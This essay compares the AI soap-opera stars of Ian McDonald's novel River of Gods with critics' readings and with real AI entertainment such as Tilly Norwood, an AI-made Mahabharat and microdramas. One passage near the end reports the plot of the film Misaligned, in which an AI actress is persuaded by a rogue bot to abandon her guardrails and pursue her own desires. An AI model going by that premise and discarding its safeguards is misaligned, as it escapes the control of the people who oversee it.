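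It is less of an answer to Steelypips, because a poor woman who marries for security and suffers for it is a stock character, however well McDonald explains her. Tangent calls Esha "a somewhat willing participant in her subjugation" but still counts the story among the year's best.

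## The novel's picture of AI entertainment, beside critics and real programmes

McDonald never sets out a theory of entertainment, but *River of Gods* and its companion stories give a fairly definite picture of what it might become once software can act. It comes down to five claims:

1. Software can be a star.
2. Audiences will follow the star's private life even when they know that somebody made it up.
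3. One show can hold a whole nation.
4. People with craft skills still work on the show.
5. The performers have purposes of their own.

By late 2026, studios in Britain, India and elsewhere had tried something resembling parts of this picture, though seldom with the results McDonald imagined.

### What McDonald has said

McDonald comes closest to explaining the show in his remarks about gossip columns and call centres, and he presents it as part of a story, not as a forecast. He could have claimed it as a forecast shortly before 2020, when Gautham Shenoy, who had reviewed the novel in 2016, asked him in an onstage interview what he had got right. According to the Bangalore Literature Festival, which hosted the conversation, McDonald answered by talking about climate change.

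In Lightspeed's *Interview: Ian McDonald*, McDonald explains how he conceived the kind of minds behind the cast. He was unconvinced by the usual idea of an AI as a miniature human being in a box, because human intelligence developed in response to a body and a society, and a program has neither. He found a better model in the Hindu pantheon, in which small gods combine into bigger gods, and those into bigger ones still. In the same way, a huge AI could consist of thousands of smaller ones, "none of which were totally conscious that they were part of a bigger consciousness".

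If that applies to the cast of *Town and Country*, the star may have argued with Najia in good faith, with little understanding of what it belonged to. This possibility also makes the fifth claim ambiguous, because the intelligence behind the show clearly wants something, but an individual performer might want something else or nothing.

McDonald's television work included *Sesame Tree*, a Northern Irish version of *Sesame Street* for which his company designed its own muppets. Like the novel's aeai actors, muppets are celebrities performed by someone else, but the series probably did not inspire those characters because it first aired in 2008, four years after the novel was published.

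John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) is a likelier influence. McDonald told SFFWorld that it was "in the mix" because it was one of the first imagined futures that had felt lived in to him. The book also has artificial television stars, a couple called Mr and Mrs Everywhere. A viewer's set can redraw them with the viewer's own face. McDonald credits Brunner only with a way of telling a story on a large scale, so the connection to the soap is a guess.

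### Two readings of the show

Critics have mostly treated *Town and Country* as a clue to the rest of the book. A 2014 review on the blog Random Alex, titled *River of Gods*, calls the show emblematic of the novel. The reviewer means that much of the novel concerns love, family and betrayal, the usual subjects of soaps, not that the novel is banal too.

The plot supports this. Khan's affair with Tal would suit *Town and Country*, as would the stories of the policeman who becomes absorbed in his job while his marriage fails and the would-be comedian who has to come home and take over the family power company.

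McDonald also structures the book rather like a soap, cutting away from each group of characters just as the reader has settled in with them. Teppo, writing in Strange Horizons, was sorry to leave each story at the end of a chapter, but only until he turned the page and found another he had been waiting for. The climax is unlike a soap because it brings all the stories together, over some 150 pages, and a soap could not do that and continue the next day.

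The other reading comes from couchtomoon, who sees the show as McDonald's impression of a nation uneasy with its past, present and future. Nobody in the book feels at home among the people they know or within themselves. The reviewer thinks the show's title "says much" about this, presumably because town and country are two ways of life that do not fit together. Mr Nandha's wife Parvati, a country woman living in the city, is an example.

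But couchtomoon also remarks that we learn little about the show. This weakens the reading, which rests on a title and the viewers' mood rather than on anything that happens in an episode. Random Alex's argument depends only on *Town and Country* being an ordinary soap with an enormous following.

### Whether technology only happens to India

In the same review, couchtomoon makes a more serious complaint, that in this novel "technology happens to India, but not the other way around". American combat robots enforce the law and collect debts. People put bindis on robots and give aeais parts in soaps, but they do not seem to take the machines apart. The reviewer expected a subculture of young people reprogramming robots for fun, and at least one robot with its serial number filed off washing dishes in the back of a restaurant, but McDonald instead offers an underground aeai industry run by a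 single mobster.

*Town and Country* is part of the answer, because it is made in Bharat and watched abroad. The Americans are trying to restrict artificial intelligence in India, not impose it. The novel's power company is also Indian, and according to Shenoy it is about to draw energy from other universes.

The novel also supplies some evidence for the complaint. The scientists who explain the aeais to the reader are American. The power company is evidently the one in which the advanced aeais have invested heavily, so its great invention serves their plans as well as India's. And because an aeai controls *Town and Country*, Bharatis no longer control their country's most impressive technology, though Americans don't either.

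McDonald thinks the future happens everywhere at once, and he is interested in what different societies do with it. "How they change it and how it changes them," he told de la Guardia, in *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com*. By that standard the novel does reasonably well, because its Indians shape technology as well as being affected by it. They have made artificial intelligence into soap stars, bridegrooms and a police force named after gods. Banerjee goes further and argues that these books depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction, which habitually treats the East as exotic and backward. But couchtomoon is right to object that the novel lacks tinkerers, and Banerjee's argument doesn't answer that objection.

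### Real stars and their private lives

The best-known real candidate for an artificial star is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress from the British studio Particle6, which was founded by the former actor Eline van der Velden. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reports that Van der Velden's team went through about 2,000 versions before presenting Norwood to the public in 2025.

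That September, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA responded that it did not consider Norwood an actor and that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered". In 2023, limits on the use of AI had been a main point of dispute in the negotiations that led to a strike by the union, and the agreement that followed restricts the technology.

Nobody cast Norwood in a film for months after her launch, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). Her first film role came from Particle6, the company that made her, which announced on 6 July 2026 that it had begun developing *Misaligned* with Norwood in the lead. She is famous mainly because people argue about whether she should exist, whereas the number one soap actor in Bharat is famous because people watch the show. A part from a producer with no stake in Norwood, or a large audience for *Misaligned*, would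 be better evidence for the first claim.

India has a real AI-made serial, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, which retells the epic in 100 episodes. The Indian company Collective Media Network generated it, and the streaming service JioHotstar launched it on 25 October 2025. Many viewers mocked it, often for what looked like a modern bedside table in an ancient palace. Software generates the images, but the stars are Krishna and Arjuna, whom Indian audiences have known for some two thousand years. The series has no equivalent of the celebrity whom the program plays and who in turn plays the part. It therefore supports the first claim about as much as Norwood does and provides no evidence for the second.

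*Misaligned* comes much closer to the second claim. It gives Norwood the same three layers as the star of *Town and Country*: a program, a celebrity and a part. She plays an AI with no lived experience of its own but access to other people's childhoods, and van der Velden promises that "art will most definitely be imitating life". But Norwood has no life for the film to imitate except the one her studio invented. The press has mostly covered real business, such as the union's objections and the film announcement. The coverage gives no sign that the public follows her romances as Bharat follows its stars' marriages.

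The plot of *Misaligned* closely resembles the end of *River of Gods*, where an intelligence made of stories searches Najia's childhood for something real. Machines that lack a past and borrow one were familiar long before 2004. In *Blade Runner* (1982), for instance, an artificial woman has the childhood memories of her maker's niece. Two writers who start from that idea can easily arrive at similar plots, so the resemblance doesn't show that McDonald predicted the film or that anybody at Particle6 had read him. The same goes for the other resemblances between the novel and real programmes, since a writer who worked in television could see where parts of the business were heading without causing any of it.

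The closest of these cases to a meta-soap involves a human actress. In August 2026 the Indian broadcaster Zee and Google began a joint campaign with a short film about Amandeep Sidhu, who plays Sneha in the serial *Ganga Mai Ki Betiyan*. According to Open Magazine's *Saas, Bahu & Search Bar*, the film shows Sidhu backstage, talking to a make-up artist who plans to leave and open a beauty salon. They consult AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and Sidhu then turns to the camera and invites viewers to try it. The backstage conversation is also a performance, but the campaign relies on viewers caring about it. This supports McDonald's idea of what audiences will accept, but does not show that they would accept it from software.

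### One show for a nation

B.R. Chopra's *Mahabharat*, made without AI, drew so many viewers across India that streets emptied on Sunday mornings when state television broadcast it between 1988 and 1990. Most viewers then had very little else to watch. The AI-made version of 2025 had to compete with everything else on JioHotstar and on other services.

AI may make it harder for any one programme to dominate. In 2026 Globavend announced that *The Wolf King's Forbidden Bride*, a drama made on its AI production platform, would appear on DramaBox, an app for microdramas. Microdramas are stories of 60 to 90 minutes cut into dozens of vertical episodes of one to three minutes each. The first few episodes are free, and after a cliffhanger the viewer has to pay, subscribe or watch an advertisement to continue. A Western microdrama usually costs between $100,000 and $250,000 to make, according to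 TVREV's *AI Doesn't Need To Pass The Turing Test, Just The Cliffhanger*, and AI could cut that cost sharply.

DramaBox claims more than 90 million registered users, but that figure covers the whole app, including people who signed up once and never came back, and doesn't measure how many watched the wolf king. Even if all of them had, the audience would be smaller than the hundreds of millions who watch *Town and Country*. Globavend's shares fell about 60 percent on the day of the announcement.

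Annie Krukowska, who wrote the TVREV article, expects thousands of producers to make such dramas once they are cheap to make. Value would then move from the programmes to the platforms that decide who sees what. She runs a company that advises platforms on making money, so she has a reason to like this conclusion, but her reasoning is sound. If she is right, real AI entertainment fits the third claim worst. A nation might still spend its evenings on one app, but with each viewer watching something different, people would have no common story to talk about at work.

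### The people who still work on it

The fourth claim holds up best. Particle6 plans to make *Misaligned* with directors, writers and editors alongside AI specialists. Televisual reports that the studio has retrained a team of more than 30, including film-makers, technologists and actors. Some of the actors at Particle6 now work on the software, whereas in the novel software has taken the actors' jobs and left Tal designing the sets.

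IBC quotes Van der Velden as insisting that AI can support high-quality film-making "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement, and time". She has an obvious motive for saying so, since she hopes to recruit from an industry that largely resents her. The size of her team is better evidence. The bedside table in the *Mahabharat* also supports her claim, because a set designer with Tal's job would probably have noticed it.

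Globavend, a less comforting example, advertises "end-to-end AI-assisted production". TVREV points out that it has not disclosed how many people were involved. The number may well be small, because microdramas depend on being made quickly and in large numbers, and their audience tolerates many flaws.

Staffing levels in 2026 are also a poor guide to 2047. AI tools are improving quickly, and a team of 30 may be necessary this year and excessive in three years. Tal's job is harder to explain than Particle6's staffing, because an intelligence far beyond the human level runs *Town and Country* and could surely design its own sets. Perhaps it employs Tal for the same reason it took an interest in Najia, to have something in the show that it did not make up itself. McDonald may also simply have needed a human being inside the production.

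### What the performers want

CBS News states that Norwood "is not a sentient being". A program can pursue a goal without feeling anything, so this does not quite settle whether she has purposes. But everything known about how she works suggests that a team of people directs her and that her only aims are those her makers gave her. In *Misaligned*, however, she starts to develop desires and ambitions of her own after a rogue bot from the dark web persuades her to abandon her guardrails, according to IBC. So the fifth claim is still fiction, and Norwood's studio is using it as a plot.

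Companies also use the real programmes for purposes beyond entertainment. Particle6 wants to show the film industry what AI can do. DramaBox knows which cliffhangers get people to pay, so it is studying how an audience responds to stories. The intelligence behind *Town and Country* does much the same, but out of curiosity, whereas DramaBox does it for money.

Google has the clearest purpose, which is to promote its AI Mode. Characters in two Zee serials, *Ganga Mai Ki Betiyan* and *Tumm Se Tumm Takk*, will consult it about their ambitions and decisions. The AI is a product in these stories rather than a performer. Open Magazine calls the method "prompt placement", because the character demonstrates what to ask and the answer then proves useful in the plot. Ashita Aggarwal, a professor of marketing, told the magazine that a familiar character "reduces the psychological distance" between viewers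 and a new technology.

*Town and Country* seems to have done something similar for A.J. Rao in Delhi. The declared aim of Zee's serials is to make AI familiar, and Open Magazine argues that viewers should be told when a company has paid for this. Such a notice would have helped the audience in Bharat, who know that the cast is software but not who is running it.
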